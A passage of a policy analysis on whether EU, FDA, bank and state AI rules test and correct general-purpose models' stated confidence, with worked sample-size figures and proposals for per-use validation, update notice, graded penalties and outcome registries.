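The Act distinguishes models from systems. A language model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as an interface. The high-risk duties apply to systems with particular uses. Articles 53 and 55 apply to developers of general-purpose models, whatever others build with them. Both articles took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that time have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

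Article 53 requires two sets of documentation. One is for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and it must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents.

| Information | For authorities, on request | For companies building on the model |
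|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Results of evaluations | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation criteria and metrics | Only for models with systemic risk | Not listed |
| Calibration or output confidence | Not listed | Not listed |
| Advance notice of a new version | Not listed | Not listed |

The developer must therefore tell a company building a tool to read referral letters how long a letter the model can accept, but the annex doesn't require the developer to share any test scores. The company could argue that the general wording of Article 53 also requires the developer to disclose a known tendency to overstate confidence, because that is a limitation. But Article 53 doesn't require the developer to look for that tendency, and developers seldom publish calibration results.

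Developers must keep both sets of documentation up to date, but they do not have to warn anyone before changing a model. Suppose the company finds that letters the model marks as 40% likely to be urgent are urgent only 30% of the time, so it scales down the model's odds to match. The developer then updates the model, and the same letters now get 25%. The old correction lowers that to about 18%, although 30% of the letters are still urgent. The developer would have to revise its documentation, but the company might first learn of the change from its own results.

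Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities advanced enough to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

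These evaluations are meant to find dangers that could spread widely, for example to public health or security. A developer could plausibly leave calibration out of its risk assessment, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models make confident errors too. Yet the harm from overconfidence could be large, for example if millions of people ask a model about their medicines and it confidently gives wrong answers.

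### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but developers can demonstrate compliance by following it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the transparency chapter, a developer should normally answer within 14 days when a company building on its model asks for further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The company could ask whether the developer has tested the model's stated percentages. If the developer hasn't, the company will have to test them itself.

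The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It covers the same stages as the sector rules, from evaluation to monitoring after release. Developers should make sure that evaluation results hold outside the test environment and give independent evaluators access to the model. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they should leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessment. This resembles the margin of conservatism in European bank rules, except that the Code attaches no financial cost to it. The margin covers uncertainty about how dangerous the model is, so a developer could leave a generous one without ever checking how often answers given at 90% confidence are right.

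Developers should update their risk report to the AI Office if a change to the model, such as further training or more computing power for each answer, undermines the report's conclusions. They should normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. A change that makes a model less reliable may not require an update. For example, if a developer reduced the model's reasoning effort to save money, the hospital's tool might make more mistakes, but the developer would have little reason to revise a report on large-scale dangers.

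Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to comply, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can file complaints about its developer. The Commission could in principle use these powers to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. But it would struggle to fine a developer for a mismatch, because the Act does not say how accurate a general-purpose model's confidence has to be.

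### When a builder becomes the provider

The rules on accuracy, monitoring and correction apply once someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. A company that builds recruitment software on another firm's language model and sells it under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did no training itself. When the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, that company will have to declare the system's accuracy and monitor it.

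An employer that simply asks a general chatbot to rank job applicants is a harder case. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The intended purpose is whatever the original provider specifies, including in its instructions and advertising. If the chatbot's terms forbid recruitment, the employer has clearly gone beyond that purpose and takes on the provider's duties. If the chatbot company advertises it for ranking applicants, the company has specified a high-risk use. Many chatbots fall between these cases because their makers promote them for almost any office task, and the Act does not settle who is responsible for such chatbots when employers use them to rank applicants.

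A company does not become the developer of a new general-purpose model by recalibrating an existing model's confidence percentages. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and adjusting an intercept and a slope uses almost none.

The new provider of a high-risk system may control very little of it. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This requirement takes effect with the other high-risk duties. A supplier's promise to give notice of updates would naturally belong in the agreement, but a start-up negotiating with one of the largest AI developers may have to accept standard terms.

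### FDA's two axes

In the United States, FDA's rules reach a general-purpose model only when someone builds it into a medical device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one such device, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol underlies it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers get such products cleared, does not regard UpDoc as an autonomous AI doctor.

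For products that rely more on the model, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The agency stresses on its web page for the paper that it is not guidance, even in draft, and changes no policy. FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The paper's 26 questions are still the best indication of what the agency may later recommend.

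FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash has a low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care has a high risk, even though the device only provides information in both cases. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would pose less risk than one that ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

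The FDA would judge an output by its practical effect, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The agency would also judge long conversations as a whole, because a chatbot may start with general information and end by directing the patient to act. Devices for patients may rank higher than devices for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake.

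The least directive output in FDA's examples is a score for a patient's future cardiovascular risk. Ranking it that way could understate the danger, because a score can act like an instruction when doctors already have a rule for acting on it. NICE Framingham only estimates risk, but its overestimates would have selected many more men for treatment. FDA accepts that the line between informing and directing is not sharp, so it could treat a score with a standard treatment threshold as closer to an instruction.

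The law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that FDA did not explain which generative functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each level of risk would need, or how those levels relate to the three existing device classes.

### Testing before sale

Makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for this approach to work for generative devices. The agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, which includes exams that do not cover every case they will meet. The maker would test the finished device, configured for real use, on a set of benchmarks and then confirm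 the results in more realistic conditions.

One of the ten proposed benchmark elements covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. According to Innolitics, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. This element addresses confidence far more directly than the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do. It also covers more than statistical calibration, because a device could pass by expressing doubt in words or referring the patient to a doctor, without stating a probability.

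A maker could game such a test with a device that hedges every answer, so testers would also have to count warnings on correct answers. FDA has partly anticipated this, since excessive refusal counts as a failure under another element. Two other elements would check whether answers stay the same when someone repeats or rephrases a question, and whether performance differs between groups of patients, including speakers of different dialects.

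Confirmation could take five forms:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs in a hospital but staff do not see its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgements of the device's performance on real cases
- a prospective study, which FDA would not always require

Shadow deployment would be especially useful for calibration, because the device cannot prompt treatment that changes the outcomes. Hospitals that already relied on sepsis alerts could not test Epic's second model this way. No one relies on a new device yet, so the best time to measure its accuracy without this effect is before it is sold.

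When an open-ended question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device's answer with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. This gives regulators a result they can quantify, but it measures agreement with experts rather than patient outcomes. If the panel shared a mistaken belief about a drug, a device that confidently repeated it would look well calibrated.

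In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers most of the proposed methods reasonable and notes that they have precedents for other devices. Lenz's main objection is that FDA has not explained how a maker should define what a device with varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that definition, the maker has no basis for setting a pass mark.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

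FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorising a generative device if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. Digital Health Insights lists new patient populations, altered data and updates to the underlying model as possible causes of drift.

No single method would detect all of these. Repeating a benchmark can reveal that the model has changed, but not that the patients have, because the questions stay the same. Reviewing real outputs can detect both if the sample is large enough. Suppose 5% of a device's answers are wrong and clinicians review 200 a month, so they expect ten errors. If the error rate rose to 8%, an alarm set at 16 errors would detect the rise in only about half of the following months, and it would go off by mistake in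 about 4% of normal months. Reviewing 1,000 answers a month, with the alarm set at 63, would detect the rise 98% of the time with about the same rate of false alarms, but clinicians would have five times as many answers to review. FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, which would make large samples practical but would require someone to check those systems too.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The evidence on drift supports the claim about monitoring. However, monitoring only works if someone supplies the data, and patients would bear the risk in the meantime. Innolitics also has a commercial interest, since it builds and sells the testing software that makers would need.

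Lenz doubts that FDA will do this. The agency has said before that data collected after sale could make up for uncertainty about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks FDA might need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. Existing quality rules, Lenz notes, require a maker to repeat its tests after a design change, but a generative device could get worse without any change to its design.

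### When someone else changes the model

Many device makers will build on a model that another company controls. FDA asks how they should detect changes to the model and which changes need FDA approval first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes options ranging from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan could cover changes that the maker can foresee, but foreseeing them may be hard when the maker doesn't know what the model's developer is planning. The maker might then have to base the plan on tests that any new version must pass, instead of describing the change.

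A contract could give the maker advance notice of changes or let it keep using a fixed version. The maker could also rerun a standard set of tests to detect unannounced changes, and Innolitics suggested to FDA in 2024 that makers do this every night. But if the developer retires the old version, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the maker may detect the change and still be unable to switch back.

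FDA also suggested a confidential file in which a developer could describe its model once for many device makers to reference. According to Innolitics, the file could include results for different groups of patients, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. That commitment would fill a gap in Annex XII of the AI Act. The scheme would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose. Applied Clinical Trials notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each maker would still have to prove that its own device was safe.

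### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device makers.

Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their technology. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises their reasoning that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is true of the model's design and of tests before sale, but less true of its performance in a particular hospital, because the hospital has the patients' outcomes. A rule that made developers responsible without requiring hospitals to share those outcomes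 would repeat the weakness of existing device law.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but it wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them, because otherwise two makers could describe similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage makers to design products to fall just below a line, and it opposes treating devices as riskier merely because patients use them.

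The Chamber dislikes the idea of testing a device's general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific clinical tasks it is meant to perform. Task-specific testing would also suit calibration tests, which need a defined task. The Chamber wants evaluations to identify what remains uncertain about a device.

Some makers may not welcome an exchange in which FDA accepts weaker evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterward. The trade group AdvaMed was among those that opposed universal monitoring requirements in FDA's 2025 consultation, MedTech Dive reported. FDA can hardly agree to this exchange if makers are free to skip the monitoring. The AMA, which represents US doctors, had called earlier in August for risk-based oversight.

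Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices able to do a doctor's job. In the United States, states license doctors, while FDA regulates products. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after FDA's 2019 proposal for change control plans.

The United Kingdom has not finished its rules either. In September 2025, its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a national commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers try out ways of testing new products under its supervision. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American officials discussed frameworks, still under development, that would better suit generative AI, according to RAPS's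 *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Banks after the exclusion

US bank regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance on model risk. Suppose one bank predicts a borrower's chance of default with an ordinary regression model, and another uses a language model to estimate it from the borrower's bank statements. Both estimates are 3%. SR 26-2 describes comparing the first bank's predictions with actual defaults as sound practice. It doesn't cover the second bank's predictions, even though the same comparison would work just as well for them.

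*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly and was slowing their careful adoption, but criticizes regulators for removing it without a replacement. Because banks must operate safely whatever technology they use, examiners can still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI, but the bank has to guess what a good answer would be.

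The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes ordinary tools such as a chatbot that drafts emails. Because SR 26-2 already covers other models, the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems.

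The first of the framework's sixteen components is a defined purpose. A bank may document what a system is for, what it may do and when a person has to step in. This would make a general-purpose model more like a product with an intended purpose, and someone could measure its performance against that purpose. The OCC grades risk by the possible consequences and the system's independence, not its sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

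Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the three components closest to confidence and recalibration:

- **Model risk:** Some existing principles for validating and monitoring models may still be useful. Banks may adapt them to a system that changes quickly, gives different answers to the same question or belongs to a vendor.
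- **Monitoring:** Metrics and thresholds may depend on the possible consequences, the system's independence, and how much its performance is likely to vary. Monitoring may cover rare but serious failures as well as average performance.
- **Testing:** How thorough, frequent and independent the tests are may depend on how much the use matters.

Ordinary sampling tends to miss rare failures. If an agent handles 50,000 payment instructions a month and gets ten badly wrong, a random check of 500 instructions has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. The bank would do better to check every large or unusual payment. Calibrated confidence would also help, since staff could review the instructions the agent was least certain about, but only if the agent's errors tend to be among them.

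Examiners may use the framework to decide what to ask. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it and does not intend it to create any enforceable standard, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework therefore has even less legal force than SR 26-2, which at least describes sound practice for banks. Existing law still applies to the second bank in the example, including the law against discrimination in lending. To use the language model's 3% to calculate its capital, the bank would also have to satisfy the binding capital rules.

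In April the OCC announced that it and the other two agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future". In May the consultancy Protiviti (2026) described this plan as a commitment to ask about AI models. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December.

### State laws and bills in Congress

The main US state laws on advanced models require developers to plan for catastrophes. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, release a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to publish how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, or to correct a mismatch. Congress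 has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A model that is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence would rarely be dangerous enough to block, even if thousands of doctors and loan officers relied on it.

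## Could the sector rules be extended to general-purpose AI?

Lawmakers could respond to overconfidence less drastically than by blocking a model if they extended some of the duties that device makers and banks already have. They could require validation for each consequential use of a model, control how providers update their models, penalise inaccurate confidence, or have users pool their data on outcomes. Existing proposals cover each of these options or something close to it, but usually only for medicine and seldom with calibration in mind.

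### Validation in each use

Under this approach, anyone who deploys a general-purpose model for a medical or financial use would have to check its confidence in that use. A hospital whose tool reads referral letters would compare the tool's stated probabilities with the specialists' decisions and correct the probabilities before staff relied on them. The duty would be the same as for an ordinary risk model, regardless of what else the language model is used for.

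In its August discussion paper, FDA would have the device maker evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model, according to Covington. Alon Bergman, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wants hospitals to do their own checks as well. He called this local validation "nonnegotiable" in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health-policy institute, and cited the Epic Sepsis Model as the reason. He also criticised a White House plan for voluntary reviews of the most powerful models, arguing that the risk to patients depends on how a clinic uses a model.

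Many deployers could not carry out such a duty alone. The healthcare groups whose comments Vaidya summarised think developers are better equipped to evaluate their own tools, and a practice with three doctors has nobody to run a study. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and other trade groups raise a related problem in a paper on banks' dealings with suppliers. They ask regulators to recognise that banks may have little bargaining power, and to support certification schemes.

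The maker and the deployer could split the work of testing. The FDA envisions makers setting the scope of their tests, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary. A maker could package the same scoring rules as software, so that a small practice only had to supply outcomes. Certification could save buyers from each repeating some of the tests, but it could not show how the tool performs on a particular clinic's patients.

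People sometimes use general-purpose AI for tasks that no company designed it for. A nurse who pastes a referral letter into a public chatbot, for example, is putting it to a medical use that the hospital may not know about. The hospital could list permitted uses and forbid others, much as the OCC's framework for examiners suggests that banks document each system's purpose, but nobody could do the same for a patient at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

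### Notice before an update

Second, the model's provider would have to announce updates, keep the old version running for a time and publish its planned changes. No one seems to have proposed this as a single package. FDA comes closest by asking how device makers could use contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to changes in someone else's model.

If a provider gives 90 days' notice and runs both versions during that time, the hospital can test the new version on several hundred old letters with known outcomes and have a result within a day. It can then fit a new correction before the switch. This would prevent the mistake described earlier, in which a correction fitted to the old version made the new one's percentages worse.

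The method works less well for conversations, because what a patient types next depends on the model's last reply. Testing conversations would require actors or new patients.

The provider would not have to keep every version forever. A lender checking last year's default predictions needs a record of the predictions, not the model that made them. The provider would need the old version mainly during the overlap and for a short period afterwards, in case the new one fails.

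Delaying updates can also be dangerous. CTA, the trade association for consumer technology companies, warned FDA that rules built for physical devices could "force genAI into static, deterministic molds" and undermine rapid safety updates. If a provider learned that its model was recommending a dangerous dose of a children's painkiller, a 90-day wait would leave the error in place.

An exemption for urgent fixes would address most of this concern. The provider could install the fix at once, tell deployers the same day and publish its tests afterwards. European bank rules already require approval for some changes, advance notice for others and only a later report for the rest. Providers might label ordinary updates as urgent, so a regulator would need to see their reasons and count how often each provider used the exemption.

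Publishing planned changes is the sector rule that would help least with general-purpose AI. A device maker can list a few changes and test each one, but the provider of a general-purpose model cannot predict how another month of training will affect the way it reads referral letters. A hospital would learn almost nothing from a notice that promises "better reasoning". The provider could instead publish a set of tests that every new version must pass, including tests of whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and report the results with each release.

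### Testing stated confidence, with penalties

Regulators could create a stricter duty based on bank capital rules. They would collect answers that a model gave with 90% confidence, check how many were correct, and impose consequences that grew with the number of errors.

The closest proposal is Levy and Perl's certificate, with a failure rate set by a public authority. But a model could pass their test while reporting 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. An article published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics supports the general direction, arguing that bank supervisors should manage the risks of generative AI by focusing more on outcomes and less on processes.

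The cost depends on how small an error the regulator wants to find. Suppose answers stated as 90% certain used to be 90% correct and are now 85% correct. The number of checked answers needed to detect the fall is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly flagging a sound model to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a decline of 0.05. A model may be reliable on medical letters but poor on tax questions, so each use needs its own sample.

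| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Checked answers for one use | Checked answers for 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 70 | About 7,000 |
| 85% | About 250 | About 25,000 |
| 88% | About 1,470 | About 147,000 |

At five minutes per answer, one expert would need about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of work, to check 25,000 answers. At an hour per answer, which a long medical summary might need, it would take more than 12 years. Experts would have to repeat the checks after every material update.

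These figures are closer to a minimum than an average. They cover only one level of confidence, and lower levels need larger samples. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 530 answers. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but language models tend to fail repeatedly on similar questions. If the questions came in groups of five similar ones, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors within each group, the regulator would need about 450 answers instead of 250.

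Testing 100 uses at once also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, about five sound uses would fail by chance in every round. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the regulator would need about 660 answers per use, or 66,000 in total. Lenz expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the main challenge in FDA's proposed clinical tests, and FDA has asked for advice on both.

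Graded consequences make some false alarms tolerable, because a mild response to weak evidence does little harm. A scheme for 250 answers stated as 90% certain might look like this, with illustrative limits:

| Wrong answers | Consequence | Chance if 90% are correct | Chance if 85% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | None | 96% | 24% |
| 34 to 41 | A larger test, and a warning beside the percentage | 4% | 52% |
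| 42 or more | Staff no longer see the percentage until someone recalibrates it | Under 0.1% | 24% |

The chances differ slightly from the formula's because errors come in whole numbers. A model whose performance had slipped would face no consequence about a quarter of the time, but a sound model would almost never have its percentages withdrawn.

The consequences here change what users see because a financial penalty would not protect them. A bank's extra capital can absorb losses that its model failed to predict, but a fine on an AI company does not help a patient who has already acted on a wrong answer.

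A regulator would also have to find out who caused the error before penalising anyone. The provider may have changed the model, or the hospital may have started to see different patients. Running the current model on old letters with known outcomes would help to distinguish these causes. If it still does well, the patients or the letters have probably changed, and it would be unfair to penalise the provider.

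The cost seems more manageable if the duty covers only consequential uses. Ten such uses would need about 2,500 answers per round. For some, such as referrals and loans, the outcome becomes known through ordinary work, so nobody has to pay an expert to judge it, though loan outcomes arrive late. The scheme would be hardest to justify for open-ended chat, where every label costs money and the regulator would first have to decide which questions count.

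### Pooling outcomes

A small deployer may never collect enough cases. A clinic whose AI gives 20 answers a month stated as 90% certain would need more than a year to reach 250, and by then the provider might have replaced the model. Fifty such clinics sharing their results would reach 250 in about a week, provided outcomes arrived promptly.

Coleman, writing with Michael Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, proposes a shared "aggregated outcome data registry" for medical AI. Health systems that use the same device would join voluntarily. Software would extract anonymised summaries from patient records and compare the device's performance across hospitals to identify outliers. Manufacturers would not see patient data, and hospitals would not see code. The FDA would set broad goals, while hospitals, manufacturers and record-system vendors ran the registry.

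The proposal also includes repeat tests on the maker's original data, at intervals that grow longer while a device remains stable. That schedule would work poorly for a device built on a general-purpose model that is updated regularly. A device that had passed its tests for two years could behave differently the day after the provider replaced its underlying model, so an update should restart the schedule.

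Coleman and Pencina direct this extra surveillance at devices whose outputs vary for identical inputs and could harm patients. That would include many language models but miss an ordinary regression model that always gives the same patient the same score, although such models drifted badly in the veterans' hospitals. A registry meant to detect miscalibration would have to include devices based on the harm they could do, whether or not their outputs vary.

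Pooling also requires comparable records. One hospital may ask a model whether a patient is urgent, while another may ask it to rank ten patients, and the two may use different instructions and reasoning effort. Each record would need the model's version and settings, its stated confidence, the outcome, and what staff did between the model's answer and the outcome. A registry could start with uses that have a simple, coded outcome and add free-text advice once there is an agreed way to score it.

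Participation may be the bigger problem. Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But fear of lawsuits could also keep makers out, since a registry creates evidence that an injured patient's lawyer might use. Coleman and Pencina want to keep costs low so that surveillance does not increase wealthy hospitals' advantage, but they list funding among the matters still to settle. FDA's new contract with ECRI will test whether hospitals volunteer.

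### Objections to all four

General-purpose AI has so many uses that there is good reason not to require one confidence score for a whole model, but this is a much weaker reason to exempt a defined task in a hospital or bank from the sector rules. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which does not usually favor heavy regulation, asks FDA for evaluations that show where a system performs reliably and where it does not.

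Gaming is harder to prevent. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones, and users ask equal numbers of each. It could state 85% for every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but doctors could not tell from that percentage which answers to check. A test of answers stated as 90% certain would never apply to it. Its Brier score would be 0.128, only slightly worse than the 0.118 it would get by stating 95% for easy questions and 75% for hard ones. A regulator would therefore also need to measure how well the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones.

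Developers could also remove the number. *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* as showing that developers of clinical software avoid giving specific probabilities. The foundation says they do this to keep regulators from classifying the software as a medical device. If that explanation is right, a duty that applied only to systems with visible percentages would lead developers to show fewer of them. Regulators could avoid this by basing the duty on how a system is used, and by requiring a confidence measure where staff need one to decide which outputs to review.

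An accurate confidence score can still do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and, as that figure implies, 100 are wrong. Staff who check every answer and catch 70% of the errors let 30 through. If they stop checking answers marked 90%, all 100 get through. A regulator's approval might make this worse. Confidence scores are best used to direct extra attention to doubtful answers while keeping some checks on the rest, and only a test with real users can show whether staff use them this way.

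Calibration also treats all errors alike. Two chatbots could each give the right advice on chest pain 90% of the time and report 90% confidence, yet one might err by sending healthy people to hospital and the other by telling people having heart attacks to stay at home. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. The Chamber wants FDA's risk criteria to account for both kinds of harm. Eric Bressman, another University of Pennsylvania researcher in the Penn LDI interview, lists further risks that no calibration test would reveal, such as clinicians losing skills and models telling users what they want to hear.

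Stated confidence should still be tested where doctors or lenders rely on it, but passing the test should not count as proof of safety.

### Is existing supervision enough?

Some critics of new rules think supervisors already have what they need. Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues this about bank supervisors. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group of state bank regulators had already published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook could reach many small lenders.

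Supervision has an advantage over a fixed test. An examiner can ask a bank to show how often borrowers defaulted when its language model predicted a 3% chance of default, and the bank can answer from its own records. The examiner does not need the model's code or a theory of general intelligence.

Federal regulators have not decided which parts of model-risk management should apply to AI or what to expect of banks that buy it from vendors. Michelle Bowman was still asking both questions in May, in remarks published by the Federal Reserve (2026). Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face the risks of AI even if regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast. But careless banks have less to fear from ignoring those risks now that federal guidance on model risk rules out criticizing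 a bank solely for not complying with it.

The template also depends on a supervised institution with its own outcome data. It transfers well from a bank's regression model to the same bank's language model. It transfers less well to a hospital, which has outcome data but no equivalent of a bank examiner, and not at all to someone using a chatbot at home.

### Separate regimes for clinical AI

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel think medicine needs a new approach, and in *JAMA* in April 2026 they proposed licensing clinical AI that works without human supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system providing primary care in a rural clinic, for example, would first have to match the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases.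 After that, it could get a licence for a defined scope, such as taking histories and recommending next steps without prescribing. The licence would have to be renewed every year or two.

A licence of this kind would give a general-purpose model a specific purpose, which would remove one of the main obstacles to testing its confidence. The exams would add little to that testing, since a model can score well on them and still report as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The supervised period is more promising. Clinicians would be judging real cases anyway, and if the system also had to state its confidence, 250 of those judgements could show whether, for example, answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time.

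The two-year renewal period may be too long, because a provider could replace the underlying model several times before it ends. The licence would need to cover a particular version or require a new test after an update. The proposal also covers only systems that act alone, so a risk score that a doctor reads would stay under device law, with the gaps described earlier.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create specific rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating it as a commercial device or leaving it unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan. The plan could clarify who is responsible when a teaching hospital builds or recalibrates its own model. But these hospitals are already among the best equipped to check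 calibration, and the plan would do little for a rural clinic that buys its software.

### What would need new law

Regulators and companies could begin parts of all four transfers now, but most of these steps would be voluntary or limited to products that are already regulated.

| Duty | Possible under present law | Would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Validation in each use | FDA can ask for evidence on a finished device, and the EU AI Act will require accuracy figures for high-risk uses | A general duty on US hospitals to validate, or duties for uses outside the regulated categories |
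| Notice of updates | Contracts, voluntary files at FDA, or a revised EU Code of Practice | A binding duty on model providers to give notice and keep old versions available |
| Penalties for inaccurate confidence | Performance limits in the authorisation of a particular device | Automatic, graded penalties for model providers |
| Pooled outcomes | Voluntary registries, and FDA orders to makers of some devices | A general duty on hospitals and other deployers to share outcomes |

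Stakeholders in the United States disagree about whether FDA's existing framework is enough to regulate generative AI. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device makers' group AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient both before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways. Lenz thinks FDA's ideas for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, but its ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. FDA can already order some makers to collect data on a marketed device, but Coleman and Pencina note that the agency describes this authority as limited and says it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

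FDA sometimes acts before Congress legislates. Covington notes that the first predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, more than two years before Congress authorised them. FDA could similarly ask the maker of one generative device to secure advance notice of updates from the provider of the underlying model, then ask the same of later makers. This would establish a practice without a statute, but it would bind only companies that seek authorisation for a device, and the model provider could still refuse to give notice.

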